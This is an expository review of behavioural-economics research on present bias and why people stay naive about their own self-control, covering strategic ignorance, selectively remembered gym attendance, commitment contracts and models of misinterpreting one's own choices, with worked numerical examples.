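Some people have a better reason not to learn. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) studied a time-inconsistent person deciding whether to consume something that may harm her later. She can learn about the harm for free, but she may choose to stop before she knows everything. They proved that whenever she stops early, she is better off at every stage than if she had learned everything.

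*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) applied the idea to a person's knowledge of her own ability. Suppose a project takes an effort of 6 and, if it succeeds, brings a benefit of 20 later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. In advance, she wants to try if her chance of success is above 0.3, since 0.3 × 20 = 6. On the day, β reduces the benefit to 14, so she will try only if the chance is above about 0.43.

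Now suppose her chance is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.35. If she knows no more than this, she puts it at 0.5 and tries. If she learned that it was 0.35, when the day came she would not try, although in advance she would have wanted to, so she is better off not knowing. Knowing would help her if the project were likely enough to be hopeless, because it would save her a wasted effort. For example, if some of the probability of 0.35 moved to a hopeless 0.1, she would want to know her chance once the hopeless case had a probability above one in ten.

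Bénabou and Tirole prove that if one person avoids information to protect her motivation, anyone more confident in their own ability will avoid it too, because they have more to lose. But someone so discouraged that she won't try without good news will look for feedback.

In their model, the person knows her present bias, β, but is unsure of her ability, and that uncertainty keeps her working. In Christensen and Murooka's model, the person does not know how much self-control she has, and this stops her from finishing. An adviser should therefore leave the first person alone and press the second to assess her self-control.

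Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) applied the idea of helpful ignorance to health warnings in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*. Starting from Carrillo and Mariotti's model, they found that a warning given to everyone above some level of risk serves present-biased consumers better than full information. Someone whose risk is only moderately high might keep smoking if she knew the exact figure, but stop if she received the same warning as people in much greater danger.

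People also avoid information to give themselves an excuse. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58 per cent of participants ignored free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, which led those at risk to eat significantly more. But the information was about the food, and someone who ignores a calorie count might still be willing to learn about her own self-control.

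### When every lapse counts

*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes people learning about themselves from their own choices, without a separate investigation. A person cannot later recall exactly how strong a craving felt, so she judges her willpower by whether she gave in. A lapse lowers her confidence in her willpower, and she may not try next time. Fear of this can make her keep a personal rule that nobody else enforces, such as jogging twice a week.

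Suppose that on each of two weekends she can try to resist a temptation. Not trying is worth 3 to her, trying and then giving up is worth 4, and holding out is worth 10, minus a craving of 3. In the moment, the craving feels like 3/β, which is 4.3 if her β is 0.7 and 6.7 if it is 0.45. Holding out gains her 6 over giving up, so if only this weekend mattered, she would hold out with the higher β and give in with the lower one. But if a lapse would stop her from trying next weekend, then with the lower β she also loses 1 by giving in, because she would get 3 that weekend instead of 4. Holding out now gains her 7, which is more than 6.7, so she holds out even with the lower β, provided she was confident enough to try in the first place.

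The rule improves her behaviour but, like full commitment in Ali's model, prevents her from learning, because she would hold out with either value of β. Her forecast for the first weekend was right, but she may still be wrong about the last one, when she has no reputation left to protect. Personal rules can also become too strict. Bénabou and Tirole show that a strong-willed person may keep to a rule even when it does her more harm than good, because she fears looking weak to herself. They suggest this as an explanation of miserliness and workaholism.

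An experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001), which Bénabou and Tirole describe, supports part of this account. Each participant had preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in six days, but had preferred the larger sum when both were further off. The researchers then told participants that they would face the same choice five times and could decide afresh each time. A third of them switched to the larger, later sum. In a second group, the researchers also suggested that the present choice was the best guide to the later ones, and 46 per cent switched, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Some people, then, treat what they do now as evidence of what they will do later, at least when they know that the same choice will recur.

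### Does self-knowledge take deliberate effort?

Christensen and Murooka rule out this kind of inference. In their model without a deadline, a time-consistent person investigates at once, so a single idle week would prove to a time-inconsistent woman that she is time-inconsistent, if she thought about it. She can remain naive for ever only if she never does. If she had even a one in ten chance each week of realising what her delay implied, the chance that she would find out within a year would be above 99 per cent, and postponement would explain months of naivety but not decades.

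The assumption that learning about oneself takes deliberate effort is more plausible for general conclusions than for particular facts. A person can notice that she missed the gym without setting aside time to think about it. She may well need that time to work out that the missed sessions, the late tax return and the abandoned diet have a common cause. She could therefore learn from experience how she tends to behave on Mondays and still postpone the thinking that would correct her β̂.

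Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, found that present-biased students procrastinated when they had a single task but controlled themselves when they had a series of tasks. This fits poorly with the idea that people repeatedly put off the same kind of thing. It does not show that the students learned by acting, because a personal rule would also give them more reason to behave well when tasks recur. If they were learning, their self-control should start out poor on the first task and then improve, whereas a rule should help from the start.

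A direct test would give all participants the same experience and vary only whether they had to reflect on it. Over several weeks, participants would forecast how much of a tedious job they would do, and then work on it. Everyone would see a record of their earlier forecasts and results, so that poor memory could not hold them back. A randomly chosen half would have to spend ten minutes working out what the record implied about them, while the others spent ten minutes on a puzzle. Forecasts should improve equally in both halves if people learn whenever they act, but mostly in the half that has to reflect if learning takes deliberate effort.

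Offering other participants a choice of dates for the review would separate postponement from strategic ignorance. Christensen and Murooka's model predicts that a time-inconsistent person will decline a review today, and may even pay a little to avoid it, but will accept a binding appointment for a later week. Someone avoiding the review to protect her motivation would refuse any date before the work was done. People who are just busy today would also choose a later week, so the researchers should let some of those who did so choose again when the appointment arrives. Procrastinators will want to put it off again, while people who had only been busy should keep it.

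## The view that memory loses the evidence

People usually judge their own self-control from memory. If someone remembers her good days better than her bad ones, even an honest and careful review will leave her too optimistic. Ali's theorem rules this out by assuming that the Planner remembers how often the Doer gave in. Without that assumption, a false belief can persist through any amount of experience.

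### How unequal recall sustains a false belief

Forgetting alone slows learning but does not prevent it. Suppose a woman goes to the gym on 23 per cent of days and later remembers one day in ten, regardless of whether she went. Out of 1,000 days, she remembers 23 visits and 77 absences, which gives her the right rate. She needs ten times as long to collect the same amount of evidence.

Now suppose she remembers 60 per cent of her visits and 40 per cent of her absences. Out of 100 days, she remembers 13.8 of her 23 visits and 30.8 of her 77 absences. Visits make up 13.8 of the 44.6 days she remembers, or about 31 per cent. If she thinks she forgets both kinds of day equally often, she will take this as her true rate. After 1,000 days she remembers 138 visits and 308 absences, so her estimate is still about 31 per cent, but she is more confident in it.

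Nothing she remembers can reveal the mistake. If she really went on 31 per cent of days and remembered 44.6 per cent of all days at random, she would expect to remember 13.8 visits and 30.8 absences out of every 100 days. That is exactly what she finds. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2024), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, call such beliefs long-run consistent and work out how wrong they can be. If μ is the true attendance rate, ρ₁ the chance of remembering a visit and ρ₀ the chance of remembering an absence, the highest rate that a person can go on believing in is

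ρ₁μ / (ρ₁μ + ρ₀(1 − μ))

Only the ratio of the two recall rates matters, so remembering 90 per cent of visits and 60 per cent of absences would also produce 31 per cent. Someone who forgot every absence could believe for ever that she goes every day.

The error is largest when she thinks she forgets at random. If she knows she remembers visits better than absences but underestimates the difference, believing that she remembers 51 per cent of visits and 42 per cent of absences, her belief settles at 27 per cent. If she knows the true recall rates, she corrects for them and settles at 23 per cent.

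If she judges her self-control by a misremembered attendance rate, her β̂ will be wrong too. Suppose her β is 0.7, she knows the benefit of a session and how the effort varies, and the effort is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range. Her attendance is then proportional to β, so if she remembers a rate of 31 per cent when the true rate is 23 per cent, she will infer a β̂ of about 0.94. She could therefore start with a roughly correct but uncertain view of herself and become naive as she learns from what she remembers.

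Unequal recall also undermines Ali's result that optimism corrects itself. In the earlier example, a weak Doer acts 30 per cent of the time when free and a strong one 67.5 per cent. If a Planner with a weak Doer remembers 80 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of lapses, successes make up 53 per cent of what he remembers. A strong Doer is more likely than a weak one to produce such a record, so the longer he leaves the Doer free, the surer he becomes that it is strong.

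### What gym members remember

To compare people's memories with the facts, Sial and colleagues used an experiment at a gym attached to a private university in the American Midwest. They recruited 1,292 members between October 2015 and March 2016 and analysed the answers of 1,242. Members swiped a card to get in, so the gym had a record of their visits. Few were beginners, and the average member had belonged for 1,001 days.

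Each member guessed how many of the past 100 days she had gone to the gym, and then forecast her visits over the next four weeks. On average, members remembered going on 32 per cent of days but had gone on 23 per cent. About a third were right to within five percentage points, and nine in ten of the others guessed too high.

Gym members were even more wrong about their future attendance. They forecast going on 51 per cent of days and went on 36. These rates are high because the researchers paid many of them to attend, but members who weren't paid also overestimated by 15 points, forecasting 41 per cent and going on 26. Other gym studies have also found that people overestimate how often they will go.

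The researchers did not pay for accurate memories, so members had little reason to think hard. But members had agreed to share their card records and knew that an inflated number could be detected. Careless guessing would also produce errors in both directions, but these errors were mostly overestimates.

Members' memories account for less than half of their forecasting error. If the unpaid members had forecast the 32 per cent that members remembered on average, they would have been wrong by 6 points. They forecast 41 per cent, 9 points above even their flattering memories. Sial and colleagues describe a steady state in which forecasts and memories should agree, so they conclude that either members' beliefs had not yet settled or people tolerate more inconsistency than the model allows. If the first explanation is right, beliefs settle slowly, because people had been members for almost three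 years on average.

### Selective forgetting or a biased prior

People could overestimate their past visits without forgetting selectively. Someone who starts out overconfident, and forgets visits and absences equally often, will overestimate how many of the forgotten days included a visit. Her belief then distorts her memory, but enough evidence should correct the belief, which can stay wrong permanently only if forgetting is selective.

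Sial and colleagues separate these explanations by comparing members who went often with members who went rarely. A member who never went can overstate her visits only by forgetting some absences and guessing that she went on some of those days. Their estimates imply that she would report about ten visits she never made in 100 days. If she guesses that she went on 43 per cent of the days she forgot, which is close to the rate members forecast, she must have forgotten 23 absences. If she guesses a lower rate, she must have forgotten more, so she remembers at most 77 per cent of her absences.

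If members forgot the same share of their visits, frequent visitors would lose more real visits than they added imaginary ones, and they would underestimate. In fact they overestimate about as much as everyone else:

| Actual visits in 100 days | Recalled visits if members forget 23 per cent of both kinds of day | Recalled visits according to the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 23 | 28 | 32 |
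| 60 | 56 | 66 |

Each additional actual visit adds about 0.94 to the number that members recall, so they must have forgotten very few visits. By this reasoning, members are at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a visit than an absence. Frequent visitors are probably also more likely to guess that they went on days they have forgotten, which would raise the 0.94 figure even without selective forgetting. To allow for this, Sial and colleagues adjusted for how often each member had gone before the 100 days began.

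The 19-point figure depends on people counting the days they remember and filling in the rest. Some may instead estimate a typical week and multiply by the number of weeks. A member who overestimated her typical week by about 0.6 visits would overstate her total by 9 visits, whether she went rarely or often. That would produce nearly the same pattern without her having forgotten any particular day.

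A difference of 19 points is also too small to explain members' forecasts. Someone who remembers 96 per cent of visits and 77 per cent of absences would remember a true attendance rate of 23 per cent as 27 per cent. To keep believing the rate is 41 per cent when it is 26 per cent, she would have to be about twice as likely to remember a visit as an absence. This is possible, since 19 points is a minimum, but the estimates are not evidence of a gap that large.

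The possibility of a biased prior weakens other evidence of selective memory. In *Self-Confidence and Motivated Memory Loss*, Roy-Chowdhury found that teenagers made more mistakes in recalling low mathematics grades than high ones, and that their memories were more flattering after a longer delay. Pupils who think well of themselves would show both patterns even if they forgot good and bad grades equally often, because they would guess high when they forgot and would guess more often after a longer delay. Roy-Chowdhury also found that pupils' confidence followed the grades they recalled rather than the ones they had received. This is stronger evidence against the idea that memory is harmless, although confidence may also lead pupils to recall better grades.

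### Memory and awareness of present bias

Members may over-forecast their visits because they misjudge their free time, not because they are naive, so Sial and colleagues also measured their behaviour change premiums. They offered rewards of $1 to $12 a visit and asked each member how large a fixed payment she would want instead. They then split members into two equal groups by how much they had overestimated their past visits.

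| | Less biased memories | More biased memories |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated β | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Estimated β̂ | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Share of present bias that members are aware of | 47% | 25% |
| What they would pay for one more future visit | $2.53 | $0.97 |

The groups were equally present-biased, but members with more biased memories were only about half as aware of their bias. Awareness is measured as (1 − β̂)/(1 − β). For the second group this is 0.11/0.45, so members are aware of about a quarter of their bias.

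Sial and colleagues also tried to explain the results with a model in which both groups had the same β̂ but different beliefs about the cost of a visit. The model reproduced the forecasting errors, but it predicted nearly equal behaviour change premiums for the two groups, $1.42 and $1.50 for each dollar added to the reward. The measured premiums were $1.82 for the group with less biased memories and $0.53 for the other. Someone who merely expects to have more free time has no reason to place less value on the incentive's effect on her behaviour.

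None of this shows that bad memory causes naivety, and Sial and colleagues warn against reading it that way. A naive woman will fill gaps in her memory with visits because she is naive. The researchers suspect that false beliefs distort memory and that distorted memory in turn protects those beliefs. Their results match an earlier finding by Huffman, Raymond and Shvets that, among managers competing for bonuses, those who remembered their past results as better than they were also made inflated predictions.

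### Who takes up commitment contracts

Members with more biased memories knew less about their present bias but were more likely to sign up for commitments. Those who overestimated their past attendance by an extra 10 points were 2.4 points more likely to accept a contract. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, which studies the same experiment.

Gym members chose between $80 for certain and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more, yet 64 per cent chose it when it required 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12 and 32 per cent when it required 16. Many economists would take this as proof that people know about their present bias.

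But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if members stayed below the same thresholds. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted these. Among those who took a contract for more visits, nearly half also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold. No one can need both to make up for a lack of self-control. Members had not confused the two, since those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to fulfil a contract for more visits and less likely to fulfil one for fewer. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth, or accepted them because they were offered.

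Random mistakes do not cancel out in a yes-or-no choice. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option one time in ten, 14 per cent will sign. People who don't want the contract account for 9.5 of those 14 points.

Naivety also makes these contracts more attractive. A member who wrongly expects to go 14 times sees no risk in a target of 12, while a more sophisticated member expects to miss it in a busy month and lose $80. Carrera and colleagues show that if the burden of a visit is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, and exceeds the benefit at least one day in five, nobody with a β̂ of 0.8 or more should want any such penalty.

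When Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not. But 35 per cent of the members who had wanted it missed the target and did not get the money. They estimate that people who chose the 12-visit contract were on average $18.69 worse off, judged by their own long-run preferences.

High take-up therefore shows that people will accept a contract, but it is weak evidence about whether they know their β. Members of this gym who learned about their bias might stop signing contracts, so a researcher who measured learning by counting commitments could get the direction of the change wrong. In other settings, experience may make take-up more informative. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which demand for contracts was related to workers'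 time inconsistency only after they had used the contracts repeatedly.

### Pride, salience and noise

Gym members might forget absences because absences embarrass them. Bénabou and Tirole's models include such motivated forgetting, which protects a person's confidence and sometimes sustains her effort. A more mundane explanation is that skipping the gym, unlike going, leaves a member with nothing in particular to remember.

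Gym attendance cannot separate these explanations because a visit is both flattering and memorable. Smoking could, because for people trying to quit, a relapse stands out and a day without a cigarette is uneventful. If they remember the most salient events, they will remember their relapses best and become too pessimistic about themselves. If they forget what hurts their pride, they will forget their relapses and stay too optimistic.

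In their 2024 version, Sial and colleagues leave open whether memory is motivated, while in another version of the paper Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023) report suggestive evidence that it is. Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026), in *Remembering past present biases*, tested memory differently, in a classroom experiment. They asked university students to remember choices they had made on a form, where choosing the patient option took no more action than choosing the impatient one. On two occasions, the students chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. According to Corvinus University of Budapest's summary of the research, *We misremember our past decisions to seem more disciplined* (2026), students first chose between the equivalent of €25 in two weeks and the same sum in four weeks, then made eleven further choices in which the later sum grew. The point at which a student switched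 to the later sum measured her patience.

On the second occasion one option was immediate, which tempted the present-biased students. On a third visit, the researchers asked a random half of the students to recall their choices from the first occasion and the other half to recall those from the second. Present-biased students recalled choices involving immediate rewards less accurately than time-consistent students did. They remembered being more patient than they had been, switching to the larger, later sum sooner than they had.

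Bakó and colleagues say this is consistent with motivated misremembering but also consider whether noisy thinking could explain it. A student who chooses carelessly on the second occasion may look present-biased by accident. If she later reconstructs her answers from what she would normally choose, she will remember being more patient than she was, even if she has no wish to flatter herself. Students whose choices were inconsistent in either direction tended to have worse memories, which fits this explanation. Present-biased students showed different patterns from those who had become more patient when the reward was immediate, which suggests to Bakó and colleagues that noise is not the whole explanation. But noise alone would produce mirror-image errors in the two groups, so a difference between them supports motivation only if the errors differ in more than direction.

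People do reconstruct past decisions in this way. In three experiments with 500 people in total, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (*'I would not have done that'*) found that participants selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes, without noticing. To recall a decision, participants combined what they remembered with what they believed they would have decided and what they would decide now. Guessing in these games has little to do with self-control, but the experiments support two assumptions that the memory view needs: people fill gaps in memory with their beliefs about themselves, and they do not notice that they forget selectively.

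People also have flattering memories when money is at stake. Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2025), in *Investor Memory*, found that investors remember good outcomes too often, which affects their beliefs and later investments. The cause may be mood rather than pride. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, point out that people recall pleasant things more easily in a good mood, and that most people are in a fairly good mood most of the time. Several causes may also operate at once. Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, argue that people's tendency to recall whatever resembles their present situation can strengthen or weaken self-serving recall, depending on how hard they try to remember.

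Noise alone is the weakest explanation for the gym results, because it cannot explain why most of the larger errors were overestimates. Salience is enough to explain the results, though pride may also contribute. The students' choices are better evidence for pride, but Bakó and colleagues studied memory for a few decisions on paper and did not examine whether faulty memories led students to expect more patience of themselves in future.

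### Giving people their records back

If people are naive only because they have forgotten the evidence, reminding them of it should end their naivety. Carrera and colleagues tested this with members of the gym. In the first wave of the experiment, after members had guessed their past attendance, a randomly chosen half saw a graph of their actual visits in each of the past twenty weeks before everyone made forecasts. The graph made no difference to the forecasts, the behaviour change premium or how often members went.

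In the two later waves, the researchers also asked members to work out their average weekly visits while looking at the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. This lowered members' forecasts. β̂ fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while β hardly differed between members who received the information and those who did not. The share of their present bias that members were aware of rose from 30 to 49 per cent. Fewer of them accepted contracts for more visits, as one would expect if naivety had been part of the reason for accepting.

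Sial and colleagues suspect that the news about other people made members' forecasts more accurate. If members had learned from their own record, those with the most biased memories should have learned the most, but their forecasting error fell by about 5 points, compared with about 6 for the other members. The experiment cannot settle this because no group received the news without the graph, and calculating an average may also have had an effect.

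People seem readier to believe in other people's present bias than in their own. In an online experiment with a real task, Fedyk (2025), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, estimated that participants acted on a β of 0.82 and expected a β of 0.87 from others but 1.03 from themselves. News that other gym members overestimate may have prompted people to apply to themselves what they already believed about others.

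The graph's failure counts against the memory view but does not refute it. The first wave had only 350 participants, so a small effect could have gone undetected, and members may have found the graph hard to interpret. On average, members of this gym forecast much higher attendance than they remembered, so correcting their memories would not necessarily have lowered their forecasts. The graph also does not show why members missed weeks, and a member who has forgotten why she stayed at home can come up with a convenient excuse.

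Carrera and colleagues measured only the immediate effect of even the more successful message. Members made their forecasts in the same online session, minutes after reading it, and were not asked for new ones months later. The theory predicts that the effect of a single reminder will wear off if recall stays selective. Suppose the woman who remembers 60 per cent of visits and 40 per cent of absences sees an accurate record of 140 days, remembers it perfectly and believes it. Her estimate drops to 23 per cent. Over the following year she adds what she remembers of 365 new days, about 50 visits and 112 absences. Her estimate rises to 27 per cent, and will keep rising towards 31.

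To recognize her own present bias, a person who forgets some of her choices more easily than others would need either regular access to an accurate record or an understanding of how uneven her memory is. Bakó proposes decision logs, reminders and feedback to bring people's memories into line with their choices, according to a summary by Corvinus University of Budapest. With a log, she wouldn't have to remember her choices, but an accurate record may not be enough. The gym members who ignored their graphs had seen twenty weeks of accurate records just before they made their forecasts.

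## The view that people learn the wrong lesson

Someone can remember every visit to the gym and every absence and still be wrong about the reasons. The partially naive woman in the opening example would be making this mistake if she blamed her missed session on the unpleasantness of exercise. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) models someone who keeps explaining his behaviour this way. In the long run he predicts his own behaviour correctly, but he never learns how present-biased he is, and he behaves worse than if he had known from the start.

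### A student who stays too long at parties

One of their examples is a student who spends too much time at parties. Suppose he goes to one party a week and chooses only how many hours, a, to stay. His pleasure starts at a rate of φ an hour and falls by 1 for each hour he has been there. Every hour also does κ units of harm later, through tiredness and missed work, and at the party he multiplies that harm by β. He leaves when the pleasure of staying, φ − a, has fallen to βκ, so he stays for

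a = φ − βκ

hours. With φ = 12, κ = 10 and β = 0.7, that is 12 − 7 = 5 hours. The day before, when he counts the harm in full, he wishes to stay for only 12 − 10 = 2. His β̂ is 0.9, so he expects to stay for 12 − 9 = 3. If he knew himself he would still stay for 5, because knowing about β does not change it, but he would see it coming and could ask a friend to take him home early.

He is also unsure how good parties are. Let Θ be the true average quality of the parties he goes to, m what he believes that average to be, and s his impression on the night, which varies randomly around Θ. He judges each party by combining his general belief with his impression:

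φ = lm + (1 − l)s

Here l is the weight on the general belief, and we set it at 0.5.

The result depends on two assumptions. The student remembers how long he stayed at each party but forgets s, his impression of it. He is also certain that he acts on β̂, and he never revises that belief. Otherwise he reasons well, starting with an unbiased estimate of Θ and updating it by Bayes' rule.

Some evidence suggests that people misread their own tastes. Heidhues and colleagues cite an experiment by Haggag and co-authors in which people who tried a new drink while thirsty wanted it more later, as if they had mistaken their thirst for a lasting preference. They also cite Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, who found that people were less willing to repeat a hard task if its difficulty had surprised them than if they had expected it. In both experiments people misinterpreted an experience, so neither tests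 whether people misinterpret a choice, as the student does.

### How his belief settles

Suppose he starts with the correct belief, m = 12, and goes to an average party, so s = 12. He stays for 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 − 7 = 5 hours. Later he remembers the five hours and wonders what sort of party would have kept him there so long. He thinks he counted the harm as 9, so he solves 0.5 × 12 + 0.5s′ − 9 = 5 for the impression s′ and gets 16. He concludes that it was an unusually good party.

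The same mistake occurs every week. What he does is

a = lm + (1 − l)s − βκ

and what he later thinks he did is

a = lm + (1 − l)s′ − β̂κ

Setting the two equal gives

s′ = s + (β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l)

His general belief m has dropped out, so he overrates each party by the same amount whatever he believes about parties in general. Here that amount is 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4. The division by 1 − l is needed because his impression gets only that share of the weight in his decision, so to account for two unexpected hours, he has to suppose that the impression was four units better.

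His true impressions average Θ, so the ones he reconstructs average 4 more. His belief stops moving when it equals that average:

m = Θ + (β̂ − β)κ/(1 − l) = 12 + 4 = 16

Heidhues and colleagues call a belief of this kind a self-observation equilibrium. If a person acts on it for a long time, and later relies on it to interpret what he did, he finds no reason to change it. In their formal definition, m is the value of z that maximises

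E[log f(s′ − z)]

where f is the probability density of the random variation in his impressions, E is the average over many parties, and s′ stands for the impressions he infers while acting on m. In other words, m is the best available explanation of his own behaviour as he understands it. They assume normally distributed variation, for which the best explanation is simply the average of s′. They prove that in this setting there is only one such belief and that he reaches it with probability 1.

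In the table, he goes through a run of average parties, acts on his best guess of Θ as if it were certain, and gives his initial guess as much weight as the evidence from one party. In the full model, he instead allows for his uncertainty, which slows the early changes.

| Party | Believed average quality | Hours he expects to stay | Hours he stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 2nd | 14 | 5 | 6 |
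| 3rd | 14.7 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 10th | 15.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Long run | 16 | 7 | 7 |

His forecasts improve because they catch up with his behaviour, while his behaviour moves further from the 2 hours he wanted. In the long run he expects to stay for 16 − 9 = 7 hours and stays for 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 12 − 7 = 7. He also predicts correctly how much his hours will vary from party to party. His prediction gap is zero but his β̂ is still 0.9, so he only appears sophisticated. An observer who assumed that he knew how much he enjoyed parties would think he also knew his present bias.

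In an earlier version of the paper, Heidhues and colleagues object that using forecasts to test for naivety means assuming that a naive person draws no conclusions about himself. If he does draw conclusions, his forecasts may make him look sophisticated, as naive as he is, or more naive than he is.

The gym members whom Sial and colleagues studied do not fit this account neatly, because they still predicted too many visits after having years to settle on an explanation. But Heidhues and colleagues say that their model applies only when people do not selectively forget their actions, and both these members and the students whom Bakó and colleagues tested seem to have forgotten selectively.

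### Why his naivety defeats itself

If all the harm is counted, an average party is worth 2 to the student if he stays for 2 hours, −2.5 if he stays for 5 and −10.5 if he stays for 7. Present bias alone therefore makes him worse off by 4.5, and his mistaken view of himself makes him worse off by another 8. He stays too long even by the standard he applies at the party, where he counts each hour's harm as 7. By that standard, staying for 5 hours is worth 12.5 and staying for 7 is worth 10.5.

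In earlier models, naivety affected what people did today only by making them wrongly forecast what they would do later. That effect was often small and could be helpful. The student, by contrast, suffers even though his forecasts are right. If he learned his true β and corrected his view of parties accordingly, he would go home after 5 hours instead of 7, without any commitment and without becoming more patient.

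Heidhues and colleagues prove that this harm is general when a person is choosing how much of something to do. They require only that good news about tonight's party and good news about parties in general push his choice in the same direction. When he does something other than what he expected, he comes to believe there are reasons for doing it, and that belief leads him to do more of it.

This also holds for people who wish to be less patient. Suppose another student has the same β of 0.7 but likes to think of himself as spontaneous, with a β̂ of 0.5. He wants to stay for 7 hours but leaves after 5. By the same formula, he comes to believe that the average quality of parties is 8, and he ends up leaving after 3.

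For exercise, κ is negative because the later effect is a benefit. A naive person exercises less than she expected, concludes that she dislikes exercise more than she does, and then exercises even less.

A person can also reach the wrong conclusion about the future. Heidhues and colleagues analyse a version in which the student knows how much he enjoys himself but is unsure how much harm each hour does. With the same β, β̂ and l, he comes to believe that the typical harm is about 60 per cent, or (0.7/0.9)², of its true size. He then stays as long as someone who knew the true harm and had a β of 0.54.

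This differs from wishful thinking, which would lead a smoker to believe that his health will be good. A smoker who misreads himself needs a belief that makes smoking a reasonable choice, and that belief may be unpleasant. For example, he may accept that smoking is dangerous and come to think that giving up would harm him as well.

### Where the mistake still shows

The student's forecasts are reliable only while his circumstances stay the same. Suppose his courses get harder, so that κ rises from 10 to 12. He expects to give the extra harm a weight of 0.9 and cut his stay by 1.8 hours, but he gives it a weight of 0.7 and cuts his stay by only 1.4 hours. Because he stays longer than he expected, he decides that parties are even better than he had thought. His belief rises to 12 + 0.2 × 12/0.5 = 16.8, and his stay goes back up to 6 hours.

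| | Hours before | Forecast after the change | Hours at first | Hours in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student (β̂ = 0.9) | 7 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Same student if he knew his β | 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Someone who had learned his true β would correctly predict the fall of 1.4, and it would last. Asking people to forecast their response to a new incentive can therefore reveal a mistake that doesn't show up in their forecasts of everyday behaviour. In this example the ratio of the expected response to the real one, 1.8/1.4, is exactly β̂/β. Heidhues and colleagues warn that this equality is specific to the example and that the error may be larger or smaller in other settings.

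The student also overestimates how much he would respond to changes in how enjoyable parties are. If every party became 10 per cent less enjoyable, he would expect to leave 1.6 hours earlier but would leave only 1.4 hours earlier. Heidhues and colleagues describe an employee who smokes heavily during a stressful project. He correctly expects to go on smoking until it ends but overestimates how much he will cut down afterwards. In older models of partial naivety, he would instead expect to smoke less from tomorrow, even if the project continued.

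Heidhues and colleagues offer some evidence of the rebound. One study used smokers' long-run reactions to health information to estimate that they value their own lives at between $0.46 million and $2.44 million. Another used the extra pay that smokers accept for dangerous work and estimated the value at $7.32 million. If smokers react to bad news by finding new merits in smoking, the first estimate will be too low. But the studies appeared 24 years apart and used different methods, and they call the comparison only suggestive.

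Evidence on prices is less favourable to the theory. Studies of addictive goods tend to find that people respond more to a price change in the long run than at first. If smokers experience a payment as a future loss, a permanent price rise works like a rise in κ, and the theory implies that the response should shrink over time. Heidhues and colleagues can reconcile their theory with these findings only if smokers fail to allow for old prices when they look back on how much they used to smoke.

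The student's knowledge does not carry over to new settings, either. If he moves to a city where he has to learn afresh what parties are like, he again expects to stay for 3 hours and stays for 5. Similarly, a dieter can learn that he will not keep to his present diet and still be sure he will keep to the next one. Someone who had learned his β would apply it in new settings, so a clean test is whether people who have learned to predict their own behavior well in one activity start another with better forecasts than other beginners. Heidhues and colleagues think this failure to carry over knowledge explains why people seem sophisticated in a few familiar settings, such as repeated payday borrowing, and naive in most others.

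Experience also makes the student's behaviour worse. His hours rise, although at the outset he expects to stay for 3 hours at every future party. Someone who had learned about his own β would stay for 5 hours each time, or fewer if he found a way to commit himself. The rise is steeper for more harmful activities. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why people develop addiction-like habits with gambling, shopping and video games, but seldom with things that are good for them.

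Rising consumption alone is weak evidence that people have learned the wrong lesson, because real habits also make consumption rise. In standard models of addiction, past consumption makes present consumption more enjoyable, and a forward-looking addict cuts down as soon as he learns that prices will rise. The student would not cut down early, because he learns nothing about how good parties are from next year's prices. Researchers have looked for early reactions to future prices and found mixed results.

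His beliefs also become connected when logically they should be independent. His estimate of how much fun an hour's partying is tonight rose from 16 to 16.8 when the harm it does him tomorrow increased, although the harm has no effect on the fun. The theory predicts that more naive people will hold more of these convenient beliefs at once. Heidhues and colleagues point to surveys in which smokers were more likely than ex-smokers to say that smoking helps them concentrate or relax and that other activities are just as risky. People who held one of these beliefs also tended to hold the others. But people who do get more out of smoking are less likely to quit, and a smoker who wants to feel better about smoking has a motive to hold all of these beliefs, so the surveys are not evidence for this theory over its rivals.

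People may also change their beliefs about an activity to motivate themselves to do it. Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked students in a large university course how much they expected to gain from studying. The average answer rose by about 20 per cent before the exam and fell by about as much afterwards, which they interpret as students talking themselves into working. Misattribution would lower these expectations before the exam, since a naive student who keeps studying less than he planned should gradually conclude that studying isn't worth much. Both could happen on different timescales, but a researcher can't assume that someone whose opinion of an activity changes is making excuses.

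### When the question is timing

Many of the best-known examples of present bias, such as the report that someone must write on one of four Saturdays, are about when to do something. In these cases, misjudging oneself can help. Heidhues and colleagues consider a person who must divide a fixed amount of work between two parts of the day, such as the afternoon and the evening. He knows how much he needs his free time this afternoon but not how much he will need it this evening.

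A person with present bias leaves too much work for the evening. Looking back, he assumes he delayed because he was busy in the afternoon. After many such days, he believes he is usually very busy. An ordinary afternoon then seems quieter than normal, and he expects the evening to be busier, so he gets on with the work.

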